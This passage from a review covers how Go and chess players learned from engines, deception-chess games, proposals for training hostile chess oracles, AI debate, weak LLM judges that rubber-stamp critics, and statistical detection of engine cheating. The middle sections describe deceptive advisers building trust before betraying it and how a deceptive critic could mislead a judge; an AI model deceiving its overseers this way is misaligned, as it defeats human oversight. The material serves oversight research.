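Go offers far more data, but not from a controlled lesson. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it gives up compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning with its own move and 52% with the professional's, the professional's move scores 97.

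Average scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Most moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1. A novel move is the first in a game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the database contained. Novel moves used to score 0.6 points worse than other moves, and afterwards they were only 0.1 worse. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if gains of 0.6 per move simply add up, a professional's chance of winning would be about 18 percentage points higher at move 60 against an opponent who had not improved.

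Timing alone doesn't prove that engines caused this. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players' decisions, summarises other researchers' natural experiment in Go. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside did. Soldiers presumably also had less time to practise, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it is the best evidence that the engines were responsible. The paper also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that younger Go players improved considerably more than older ones.

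Professionals certainly copied some moves. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the share of human moves that match the choice of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero has risen steeply since 2017, when such a program became public. Shin and colleagues ran several tests of whether copying could explain the whole improvement:

- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. The researchers removed these, and the remaining moves still improved after 2016.
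- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Moves 21 to 50 improved too.
- When an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, any memorised line should have ended. Replies to these departures also improved.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a copied engine move would no longer count as new. Novel moves still came earlier in games than before.

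These tests rule out pure memorisation of whole games, but they are weaker evidence against copying smaller patterns. Much of opening play in Go consists of standard sequences in one corner. A professional can memorise an engine's corner sequence and use it even when the whole-board position is new, at move 25 as well as at move 5. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could still be copied, since it may be KataGo's second choice or another engine's first. Nobody has published a figure for how much of the improvement comes from copying, and the data may not allow one, because knowing when a memorised pattern fits a new board is itself a skill.

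*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) concludes that seeing only an AI's moves may not have improved human play much, but seeing its reasoning apparently did. An engine's reasoning consists of the lines it considered and its estimate for each. This finding also suggests that professionals gained understanding, because published games would have been enough if they had only been copying moves.

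### How players handle complex positions

All this evidence concerns the opening, where study helps most. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) examines positions later in the game, where several unsettled fights affect each other. The paper calls this interdependence strategic tension.

To measure tension, they turn a board position into a network. Its nodes are the groups of stones and the contested areas, which are empty regions where KataGo's forecast of who will end up in control is uncertain. They place an extra stone on a random empty point and record how the forecast changes around each node. Two nodes are strongly linked if their forecasts tend to change together and they lie close to each other, with adjustments for liberties and area size. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths.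 It is w for two nodes joined by a link of strength w, and 2w for three nodes that all have links of strength w with each other. Tension is therefore high when many parts of the board depend on each other.

Cerioli and colleagues averaged the tension at each move across games and added up the averages over the first 200 moves. In professional games the total was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, jumped in 2016–2019 and then stayed high. A straight line through the whole period explains 64% of the variation between four-year blocks (p = 0.002). The professionals' total is now slightly below that of Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine.

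The rise after 2008 fits the paper's title poorly. Cerioli and colleagues point out that it coincides with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but AlphaGo didn't beat Lee Sedol until eight years later, and it isn't obvious why professionals would have changed their style to follow much weaker programs. The jump after 2016 is easier to connect with AI.

High tension alone doesn't indicate skill, either. Beginners' games have more of it than random play, because beginners start fights everywhere and leave them unresolved. Tension then falls steadily as amateurs improve. The researchers argue from this that modern professionals have changed their style, since ordinary improvement would have lowered the tension. Professionals also haven't simply copied where engines place their stones. They play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, and more often in contact with enemy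 stones, while the tournament engines in the study play further away and make less contact.

Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points by KataGo's estimate. While both sides still had at least a 10% chance of winning, modern professionals erred on 4.4% of moves and tournament engines on 2.1%. The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to 5–10% between moves 80 and 150 and approached 15% around moves 170 to 190. Fatigue and time pressure may account for some of this rise. The researchers give no error rate for professionals before 2016, so their results show that professionals now play more complex positions, but not whether they handle them better than their predecessors would have.

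### Whether the gap narrows enough to judge the engine

Human play has improved, but engines have remained far ahead. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human Elo rating below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero's at 5,185. Taken at face value, that gap means the human would win about one game in 1,600. Engines can improve much faster than humans. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, that version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 rating points.

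A judge doesn't need to play as well as the engine, and a grandmaster who has learned one of its plans may recognise that plan later. But even right after their lessons, the four champions chose a different move from AlphaZero's in 27 of 51 puzzles. If they had been supervising AlphaZero and trusted their first choice, they would have overruled it in more than half of these positions, which the researchers had picked because AlphaZero's play there was unusual.

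None of these experiments tested judgement directly, and all of them used an engine as the standard. The grandmasters were graded on whether they found AlphaZero's move, and KataGo scored the professionals' moves, so a player who learned one of the engine's mistakes would have received credit for it. Studying KataGo's preferred moves is unlikely to reveal what KataGo misjudges, and the amateurs who later exploited its worst weakness learned to do so from a different program. A better test would mix AlphaZero's solutions with tempting moves that lose, and compare how well taught and untaught grandmasters tell them apart.

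## Choosing among stronger advisers when some deceive

Players in the Lebanese experiment wasted much of the master's advice even though he was honest. Using advice is harder when some advisers want the player to lose, because the weak player must choose among the moves stronger players suggest without knowing who is lying. An adviser's skill is no longer a reason to trust him, because a skilled liar is better at hiding what is wrong with a move.

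### Deception chess

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, suggested testing this with chess players. He wanted a model of people who ask AI systems for help making AI safe but can't tell whether the answers are honest. *Lying to chess players for alignment* (Zane, 2023) turned the idea into a game with three levels of strength. Player A, the weakest, chooses the moves. Player B, the opponent, would normally beat A. Three advisers, all stronger than B, recommend moves to A and argue for them. One wants A to win and two want A to lose. A knows this, but not which adviser is which.

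Zane banned engines because the advisers had to give their own reasoning, or a lie presented as their own reasoning, and nobody can do that for a move Stockfish chose. He also ruled out test games from the current position. He wanted long time limits, but the two games he managed to organise had three hours each.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player A | Alex, roughly 800–900 on the US scale | Max, new to chess |
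| Opponent (a weak setting of the engine Komodo) | Roughly 1200–1300 on the same scale | 1400 on Chess.com, somewhat inflated |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 on the same scale | Roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |
| Player A's guess about the advisers | Wrong: 70% sure that one of the liars was honest | Right about both liars |

When all three advisers agree, the honest one is among them, so Alex treated agreement as a strong signal. But agreement is only as reliable as the honest adviser's judgement. In *Deception Chess*, his report on game 1, Zane, the honest adviser, describes a pawn advance on move 17 as White's first big mistake. Adam, one of the liars, suggested it, and Zane let it pass because he had overlooked Black's best reply.

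The other liar, Aphyer, planned to earn Alex's trust with good advice and then betray him. On move 21, Aphyer thought moving the queen to d5 was clearly best, so he made up a worry that it might get trapped there. Alex believed him and played a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie had saved Alex from a possibly losing blunder that the honest adviser supported.

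Adam was less subtle. He kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was bad, and later explained that he couldn't back down, since an honest adviser wouldn't let two liars talk him out of a move. Suspicion also hurt the honest side. On move 30 Zane recommended a pawn push that would have led to a simple win, but nobody trusted it because it looked like a sacrifice. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should hold back good moves that look suspicious.

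Alex won without working out whom to trust. He mostly judged the moves rather than the advisers, avoided risky positions, and found that he could recognise good moves he would never have thought of himself. The result is mildly encouraging, but the liars had given him mostly good advice for half the game, and Komodo gave away pawns and then collapsed. Aphyer thought he could quite likely have ruined Alex's position with 15 more moves.

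In game 2 a much cruder lie succeeded. On move 22 Max could take a rook with his knight, but White's queen was attacking his queen. Blake, one of the liars, told him to take the rook. Conor, the honest adviser, called this a horrible blunder. Max was afraid of running out of time and took the rook immediately. White then took his queen, and checkmate followed on move 34. Afterwards Max was sure Blake had lied, and once he learned there had been two liars, he named the other with 90% confidence. He may have worked this out only after losing his queen.

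### Whether confusion spoiled the test

Max was unsure of chess notation, and at least once he played a different move from the one his advisers meant. Zane thought this confusion and the lack of time were flaws in the test. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people who rely on AI advice about a hard problem will also be confused and short of time, so the experiment should include both. He thought good advisers should anticipate a beginner's errors and prevent them. Another commenter replied that someone who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers, and compared the situation to giving his grandmother a difficult programming task. Zane answered that people in the real situation will at least know what they are trying to achieve, even if they don't know which actions will work.

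The two sides want to measure different things. The confusion belongs in a test of whether a beginner can use expert advice under realistic conditions. Measuring how much harm the liars did requires a comparison in which the same beginner plays with three honest advisers. A commenter on Zane's original proposal had suggested this control, but neither game included it. Max's loss is therefore weak evidence about deception, even though a liar recommended the move that decided it.

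### Judging advisers by their record

Alex also noted who had recommended the moves that turned out badly. Over a long series of decisions this might seem the safest method, but Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, found that a liar can exploit it. In their experiments, which did not involve chess, a client bets on black or white in each round and hires one of two advisers. Both advisers see the true odds. The client sees both recommendations and then the result. In the researchers' model, the client's trust in adviser 1 changes from w₁ to

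w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

where w₂ is the trust in adviser 2, and each c is the probability that the adviser had given to the colour that won.

Suppose the client's trust is 0.8 in adviser 1 and 0.2 in adviser 2, so it hires adviser 1, and black has a 5/9 chance of winning. If both advisers report this chance honestly, trust doesn't change and the client keeps ignoring adviser 2. If adviser 2 instead says white is certain to win, and white does win, c₁ is 4/9 and c₂ is 1. Trust in adviser 2 then rises to 0.56, and the client switches to it. This happens four times in nine. The other five times, adviser 2 loses all trust, but it has little to lose near the end of the game because the client was already ignoring it.

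The researchers programmed a milder liar for their seven experiments, which had 802 participants. It was honest when hired. When the client ignored it and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite colour with medium confidence. It was no more likely to be right than its honest rival, yet it gained more influence over the 20 rounds. Its lies served to win clients, whereas a liar in deception chess is trying to make the player lose. He must at some point use the trust he has gained to pass off a bad move, which gives the player a chance to catch him.

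### The proposal to build chess oracles

Three years before Zane's games, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed using machine learning to create deceptive advisers. They use "oracle" to mean an AI that can only exchange messages. Their design has four players: an advisee, its opponent, a friendly oracle and an oracle that wants the advisee to lose. The advisee gets one of the oracles at random and knows the odds of each, but not which one it has. Before each move the oracle sends a message, which might be a single move or several moves with reasons. The advisee and both oracles learn together over many games, much as AlphaZero did. The opponent trains separately so that it doesn't adapt to the oracles. All four players are programs at first, but humans could later take the advisee's place.

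The main result would be the probability of friendliness below which the advisee ignores the oracle. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20% for people who hope to use untrusted AI. To measure it, the experimenters could have the advisee choose a move first, then let it keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed.

A player can have good reason to follow advice without being able to judge it. If a prize is behind one of ten doors, a player who knows nothing should follow any adviser with more than a 10% chance of being honest, because a random guess has only a 10% chance of being right. A chess player in a hopeless position also has little to lose by following a probable liar. The experimenters would have to exclude such positions.

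Miller and colleagues also explain when good advice can prove that an adviser is honest. Suppose a player opens two doors, one after the other, and can find a great prize worth 10 and a small one worth 2. An oracle that reveals the great prize first must be friendly, because a hostile one would be giving the player 10 to keep at most 2 from them. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. If there is also a trap that takes 50 from the player, but only when it is behind the second door opened, a hostile oracle benefits from giving away 10 to win the player's trust. It therefore behaves just like the friendly one at first, which is called a pooling equilibrium.

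Chess is closer to the version with the trap, because one bad move can cancel forty good ones. Aphyer's plan relied on this. Miller and colleagues had also pointed out the plan's danger, which is that strong advice may bring the player to a position he can win without further help, and this is roughly what happened to Aphyer.

Nobody appears to have built the oracles. AlphaZero's method would not be quite enough to train a hostile oracle to deceive people, because the oracle can't learn from self-play which bad moves look good to a human.

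### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two advisers argue against each other. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a weaker judge decides who won. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Max's 22nd move shows how this is meant to work. One debater recommends taking the rook. The other replies that White's queen then takes Black's. The first must now show how Black wins the queen back, and he can't. A judge who knows only that a queen is worth about nine pawns and a rook about five can decide who is right. The judge has to look at only one line, in which each debater has chosen the best moves for his case, instead of checking every possible reply. That line is good evidence only if both debaters are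 strong. On move 17, Zane missed the reply to the pawn advance, so nobody refuted the lie.

The same method can settle questions outside games. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks her how many are below 500,000 and how many above. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two figures must be wrong too, and Bob picks it. After about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge with little computing time can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. This class includes perfect play in games with a suitable limit on their length, but probably not in generalised chess without such a limit.

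"AI safety via debate" also describes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

In a board game, however, the debaters can play out the game. Irving and colleagues give the example of two copies of AlphaZero disputing a Go move by playing to the end, so that a novice can see who won. A commenter on Zane's proposal suggested that player A could make the advisers do this every turn and copy the winner's move, since even a liar can win only by playing well. Zane ruled this out because nobody can test a plan for advanced AI in a distant galaxy before using it. Another commenter objected that no clear line separates a test game from an argument in which one adviser names a winning move and the other names the reply. Limiting each adviser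 to one recommendation and one answer would help, but it would also remove much of what makes debate useful. We can learn little from a chess debate with unlimited moves about areas where nobody can play out the consequences.

In shorter debates, the judge has to make a difficult assessment at the end of each line. In November 2023, Richard Willis posted *AI debate*, which gave two chess positions with written arguments for rival moves. Five readers chose a side in the first, and three of them, including a player rated 2100, chose the deceptive one. The two moves were fairly close in strength, so this result doesn't mean much.

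The second position was a better test, because the honest side's move was worth +2 and the deceptive side's −2. One reader, who put himself at around 1450, questioned both sides at length and even tried a bluff. In the end he was 75% confident in the deceptive side and played the losing move. The deceptive side had shown him a line in which White wins material. The line seems to have been accurate as far as it went, but Black was winning anyway. Six moves later, even with an engine's analysis, the reader couldn't see why. He had never asked the honest side about that line. Willis concluded that arguing over tactical lines wouldn't settle such disputes, because there are too many continuations, and that both sides can appeal to general principles equally well.

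### Experiments with weak judges

Researchers now test debate mostly on language models, AI systems that read and write text, with a weaker model as the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, on nine sets of questions. Debate gave more accurate verdicts on all nine, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Judges did clearly better with debate than alone only when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see. Otherwise the gains were small or absent. The models tested are long out of date.

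*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tests a form of debate in which no model has to argue against its own assessment of an answer. A strong model proposes a solution, a critic (the same strong model) agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points, though one of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. The other two pairings showed no significant difference.

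*When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems, for a total of eight combinations of task and models. The scores below are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. Unlike plain accuracy, macro-F1 penalises a judge who approves everything. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Strong model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
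|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
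| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes for debate, all with judges above what they call a capability threshold. That count is correct when debate is compared with consultancy. But on maths, all three judges did worse with the consultant's arguments than with the solution alone, and for gpt-oss, debate only undid that damage. Compared with seeing only the solution, debate clearly helped in four of the eight cases.

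The judge's ability to solve the problems does not fully explain the threshold either. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone and gained a great deal, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing. According to the May paper, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Among the correct post-debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the successful judges had done their own checking in 91 to 100% of cases. For gpt-oss-20B on code, the figure was 82% with a consultant and 31% in debate, where it mostly summarised the arguments. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in the successful pairings, so one good objection provided nearly all the benefit.

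Even a successful judge, Qwen3.5-35B, relied heavily on its critic. When judging code, it had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap arises because critics tend to fail on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges are mostly "rubber stamping". A commenter objected that this isn't adversarial debate, since the critic is free to agree, and they accepted the description. None of the critics was trying to mislead the judge, and a deceptive critic could easily mislead a judge that relies on it this much.

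## How statistics reveal engine help in a game

In deception chess, everybody knows that the player has advisers. When a player secretly consults an engine, officials sometimes find a phone or an accomplice, but often the moves are their only evidence. They can run the game through an engine and count how often the player chose its top-ranked move, but that count alone proves little, because honest players choose that move about half the time.

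### Honest agreement

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the only method of this kind approved by FIDE, the International Chess Federation. Regan (2025) reports in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* that honest players rated 1400, an ordinary club level, match Stockfish 16 on 39% of their moves. Those rated 2800, the level of the world's best, match it on 61%, a difference of only 22 percentage points.

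Part of this agreement comes from forced moves. When one player captures a queen, the other recaptures, as the engine would. Regan calculates that if a fifth of all positions have a forced or obvious best move, agreement on the rest ranges from almost 25% to just over 50%. A game full of exchanges and direct threats has more forced or obvious moves, so both players will match the engine more often.

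Players also know many opening moves by heart, often from studying with engines, so Regan starts counting at move 9. By default, he stops after move 60. Strong players' preparation can go much deeper than eight moves, so skipping those moves excludes only part of it, though he can adjust the range.

People who check an opponent's game at home tend to overestimate how closely the moves match an engine's. An engine changes its preferred move as it searches deeper, and a suspicious player may count a match if the engine ranked the move first at any point. The player may also pick out the ten moves that match best. Regan avoids both errors by analysing whole games with the same engine settings every time.

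### From engine values to move probabilities

A fair test must account for how hard each move was to find. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) does this by having the engine score up to 50 legal moves in each position, which in practice covers nearly all the reasonable ones. If one move is far better than the rest, most players will find it. If five moves are about equally good and the sixth is much worse, each of the five should have about a 20% chance of being played.

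Their model turns the engine's values into probabilities in three steps. The first measures how much worse each move is than the best one. If the best move is worth v₀ pawns to the player and another is worth vᵢ, the scaled difference is

δᵢ = ∫ dv / (1 + |v|), taken from vᵢ to v₀

This scaling makes an error count for less when one side is well ahead. A drop from 0.00 to −0.50 gives a δ of 0.41, while a drop from +3.00 to +2.50 gives only 0.13. Regan and Haworth chose the scaling because, in more than 150,000 games, players gave up more value per move in lopsided positions.

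The second step brings in the player's skill:

yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

The best move has a y of 1, and worse moves have smaller values. The parameter s, called sensitivity, describes how well the player perceives small differences between moves, and a lower s is better. A higher c, called consistency, means fewer large mistakes. According to *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), a blog post on the model, s has its greatest effect when the difference in value is small.

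In the third step, every move gets the probability

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ)

where p₀ is the probability of the best move. The probabilities must add up to 1, and this determines p₀.

To connect s and c with ratings, Regan and Haworth collected games between players rated close to 1600, 1700 and so on up to 2700, with at least 5,000 positions in each group. For games from 2006 to 2009, they settled on s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 at 2700, and s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 at 1600. The table uses these values for two invented positions with three legal moves each.

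| Values of the three moves | Probabilities at 2700 | Probabilities at 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00, −0.10, −0.50 | 67%, 31%, 2% | 59%, 31%, 10% |
| 0.00, −2.00, −3.00 | 94%, 5%, 1% | 81%, 12%, 7% |

The club player is more likely to match the engine in the second position than the elite grandmaster is in the first. In the first position, the two players choose the second-best move equally often. They differ mainly in the half-pawn mistake, which the club player makes five times as often.

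On average, the model fits real players well. For players rated 2700, the expected agreement was 56.2% and the actual agreement was 56.3%. At 2000, the model expected 46.9% and the actual figure was 46.1%. At 1600, it expected 44.0% and the actual figure was 42.9%. The model's errors mostly put the honest rate slightly too high, which favours an accused player.

The method makes the rough assumption that each move is a separate decision, although players follow plans that last many moves. It also needs an engine clearly stronger than the players being measured, by 200 to 400 rating points according to the slides for *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*. The engine in 2011 was Rybka 3 at a search depth of 13, which Regan and Haworth place at about 2650 to 2700, too weak to meet this standard for grandmasters. Today's engines easily meet it.

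### Expected agreement, expected error and the z-score

Adding up p₀ over all the positions that a player faced gives the expected number of matches. If M is the actual number, the z-score is

z = (M − Σp₀) / √(Σp₀(1 − p₀))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from the expected number. It is calculated as if the moves were independent. They aren't quite, so *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) uses margins of error adjusted after tests on real games.

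The same probabilities give an expected error. In each position, the model multiplies every move's δ by its probability and adds up the results. The average over all positions is the error an honest player of that rating should make, about 0.06 at 2700 and 0.13 at 1600 on the scaled measure. A much smaller error is suspicious even if the player did not often choose the engine's first move, because a cheat can deliberately pick the second or third choice.

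FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) list three tests in Regan's method: matches with the engine's first move, choices of a move tied for the highest value, and the average scaled error. Each test gives a z-score, and the method combines the three into one. The tests overlap a great deal, since a player who chooses the engine's first move also makes no error by the engine's scores. Three high z-scores are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if the tests were independent.

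When Rybka gave several moves the same value, players chose the first on its list more often than the others, although they had never seen the list. Regan and Haworth suspect that this move had looked better early in the search, and perhaps to humans too. They correct for this by subtracting 0.03 pawns from the values of the other tied moves.

Analysts can also work backward from a player's moves to a rating, by finding the s and c that best fit the moves and then the rating to which those values correspond. This intrinsic performance rating measures how well someone played without using the results of the games. For a 2013 tournament between engines, Regan and colleagues obtained 3083 from 11,024 moves, with a margin of about 21 points either way (two standard deviations). The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of moves, so for a player's 250 moves in one event it would be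 nearly seven times as wide, around 140 points. It is therefore not very unusual for a 2400 player to perform at 2500 in one tournament.

### How human and computer choices differ

Regan and colleagues also compared 726,120 moves from human tournaments between 2010 and 2012 with games that engines played against each other. People made larger errors the further either side was ahead. In engines, this effect was about half as strong, and their errors hardly changed with the size of their own lead. Part of the human pattern may be sensible, since a player who is winning easily can lose some of the advantage and still win, but the researchers could not fully separate this from a failure to notice small differences.

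They also found that, given the same evaluation, human players scored 2 to 3% less when they had to move than when their opponent did. The likely reason is that whoever moves has the first chance to blunder. The effect was absent in games between engines.

These patterns are probably too faint to catch an individual. To detect a difference of 2%, Regan and colleagues wanted at least 41,000 moves, many more than a player makes in a year of tournaments.

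The most useful finding for cheating cases is that humans steer games towards positions with few reasonable moves, even when they have engines to help them. For a player rated about 2500, the model gives an expected agreement of 48.0% on positions from the 2013 engine tournament and 54.5% on positions from tournaments in which humans openly used engines and made the final choice. This difference of 6.5 points is about as large as the gap between typical players rated 2700 and 2200. Two players' raw percentages can therefore differ by this much purely because of the positions they faced.

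### From a z-score to the chance of guilt

Suppose the model predicts that a player will match the engine's choice on 135 of 250 moves, or 54%, and the player matches it on 155, or 62%. If the probability of a match is 54% on every move, the standard deviation is √(250 × 0.54 × 0.46), or 7.9 matches. The 20 extra matches give a z-score of about 2.5. An honest player would match the engine at least this often in about one in 180 tournaments.

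The mix of positions affects z even when the average chance of a match stays the same. Suppose 50 of the moves were nearly forced, with a 95% chance of a match, and the other 200 had a chance of about 44%. The expected number of matches is still 135, but nearly forced moves add little random variation, so the standard deviation falls to 7.2 and z rises to 2.8.

An honest player has a one in 180 chance of such a score. This is easily confused with the chance that a player with such a score is honest, which also depends on how common cheating is (the base rate). If one in 500 of 100,000 players cheats and a test catches 80% of cheats at this threshold, it flags 160 of the 200 cheats and about 555 of the 99,800 honest players. Only about 22% of the roughly 715 flagged players are guilty.

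In general, if b is the base rate, w the share of cheats that the test catches (its power) and a the share of honest players that it flags, the chance of guilt is

bw / (bw + (1 − b)a)

Regan estimates the base rate of cheating at about one in 10,000, or perhaps one in 5,000, for games in person, and at nearly one in 50 online. The table applies the formula to these rates and to the invented one, assuming a power of 80% throughout. This overstates the power at higher scores, which fewer cheats reach.

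| Share who cheat | Guilty if z is at least 2.5 | At least 4.25 | At least 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4% | 88% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 500 | 22% | 99.3% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 50 | 75% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

(The first column uses the example's chance of one in 180.)

A z-score of 4.25 is therefore nearly conclusive online, but over the board about one in every eight players flagged could still be innocent. The base rates are uncertain, because nobody can count the cheats who are never caught. They are also averages across all tournament players, so they no longer apply if an arbiter has seen a player looking at a phone in the toilet. In that case, a much lower z-score may be enough.

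### Testing many players at once

An event with 180 honest players should produce about one z-score of 2.5 or more, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Someone who looks through the results for the most suspicious player has in effect tested all 180, even without calculating a z-score for each. So a score that would be striking for a player named in advance is quite ordinary for one found this way.

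Scoring every legal move also takes a lot of computation. Regan and Haworth needed six to eight hours of processor time per game. In *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, Acher and Esnault (2016) used Stockfish to find only the best line in each of 270 million positions, leaving out well-known openings. Even this would have taken a single machine about 50 years.

Regan therefore starts with a screening test that needs little computation. It compares a player's engine matches and errors with broad averages for the rating and converts the result to a scale on which 50 is normal and the standard deviation is 5, like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. The scores can be ready within an hour after the games end. A score of 65 should occur about once in 750 honest performances, and a score of 70 about once in 30,000. Events with FIDE-rated prizes produce nearly 100,000 performances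 a year, so about three honest players should pass 70 every year.

In 2023 Regan found a score of 75 from a player rated in the 1400s who won only 4 points out of 9. If the bell curve held exactly for the screening test, 100,000 performances a year would produce such a score about once in 35 years. More likely, broad averages are too crude for extreme cases because they ignore the particular positions a player faced.

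Regan insists that only the result of the full test can support a judgement. He reports that the full test most often shows that the positions were more forcing than usual. Players with a screening score above 65 often turn out to be completely normal. He has also resisted technology that would make full results available quickly at the tournament, because he doesn't want officials to rush to a verdict.

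### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE's current regulations, in force since November 2024, set three thresholds:

- **5.00** for games over the board, when there is no other evidence. An honest player reaches this about once in 3.5 million tests.
- **4.25** for online games, again without other evidence. The chance is about one in 100,000.
- **2.50** in support of other evidence, such as a hidden device or suspicious behaviour on video.

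FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) already included the first and last of these. The lists of FIDE Council decisions from December 2025 (FIDE, 2025) and August 2026 (FIDE, 2026) do not mention a change to the thresholds.

A player who passes the 5.00 or 4.25 threshold is presumed to have cheated, and once FIDE opens a case, the player has to prove otherwise. This rule is defensible only if false alarms are very rare. FIDE aims for "comfortable satisfaction", the Court of Arbitration for Sport's standard of proof, which it takes to mean 99 to 99.9% confidence in chess cases. It estimates the odds at the online threshold as about 1,000 to 1 and says the in-person threshold is set at a similar level.

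With Regan's base rates and a power of 80%, the odds that a player who reaches the threshold cheated are about 1,500 to 1 online. Over the board they are about 280 to 1 if one player in 10,000 cheats and 560 to 1 if one in 5,000 does. The higher over-the-board threshold of 5.00 therefore doesn't quite make up for the rarity of cheating in person, although the odds still fall within FIDE's range. Its drawback is that a player who takes help on only a few moves can easily stay below it.

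FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if its only basis is that a player did better than their rating suggests. It can also punish people who make reckless accusations. ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over public statements about other players.

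### What online platforms add

Online sites have far more games to check than FIDE. According to *The Board Report* (2026), players on Chess.com, the largest site, played 2.6 billion games in the first quarter of 2026. A year earlier, the site was analysing about 20 million games a day, according to its page *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. Each game has two players, so applying FIDE's online threshold to every performance would flag about 430 honest players a day, and even a threshold of 5.00 would flag about 11.

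The sites can reduce such errors by analysing a player's games together and by using evidence other than the moves. Lichess has two detection programs, Irwin and Kaladin. Irwin looks for play typical of engines, and Kaladin looks for play that is unusual for the particular player, as a contributor explains in the forum thread *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?*. Another thread, *automatic cheating detection system*, adds that Irwin uses accuracy and the time spent on each move.

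Move times can help reveal engine use because people usually recapture a piece at once and think longer about hard decisions. Someone who copies moves from an engine may take about the same few seconds for both. A careful cheat can vary the delays, but must then judge which moves ought to look difficult.

Chess.com also looks for software on the player's side. *Fair Play Update*, one of its monthly reports, describes detecting browser extensions that help users cheat. Unlike a high z-score, this evidence doesn't depend on how well the person played.

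Chess.com has its own monitoring software, Proctor, for events with prizes. Since September 2025 every participant has had to use it, including the more than 400 players in each Titled Tuesday, a regular tournament for players with official titles. The site's *Fair Play Update* (2025) for November reported significantly fewer cases of cheating in these events since the requirement began, and nearly all of the 16 titled players banned that month had cheated in ordinary games. Chess.com credits Proctor with deterring cheats, which is plausible, but a fall in detected cases could also mean that the remaining cheats hide better.

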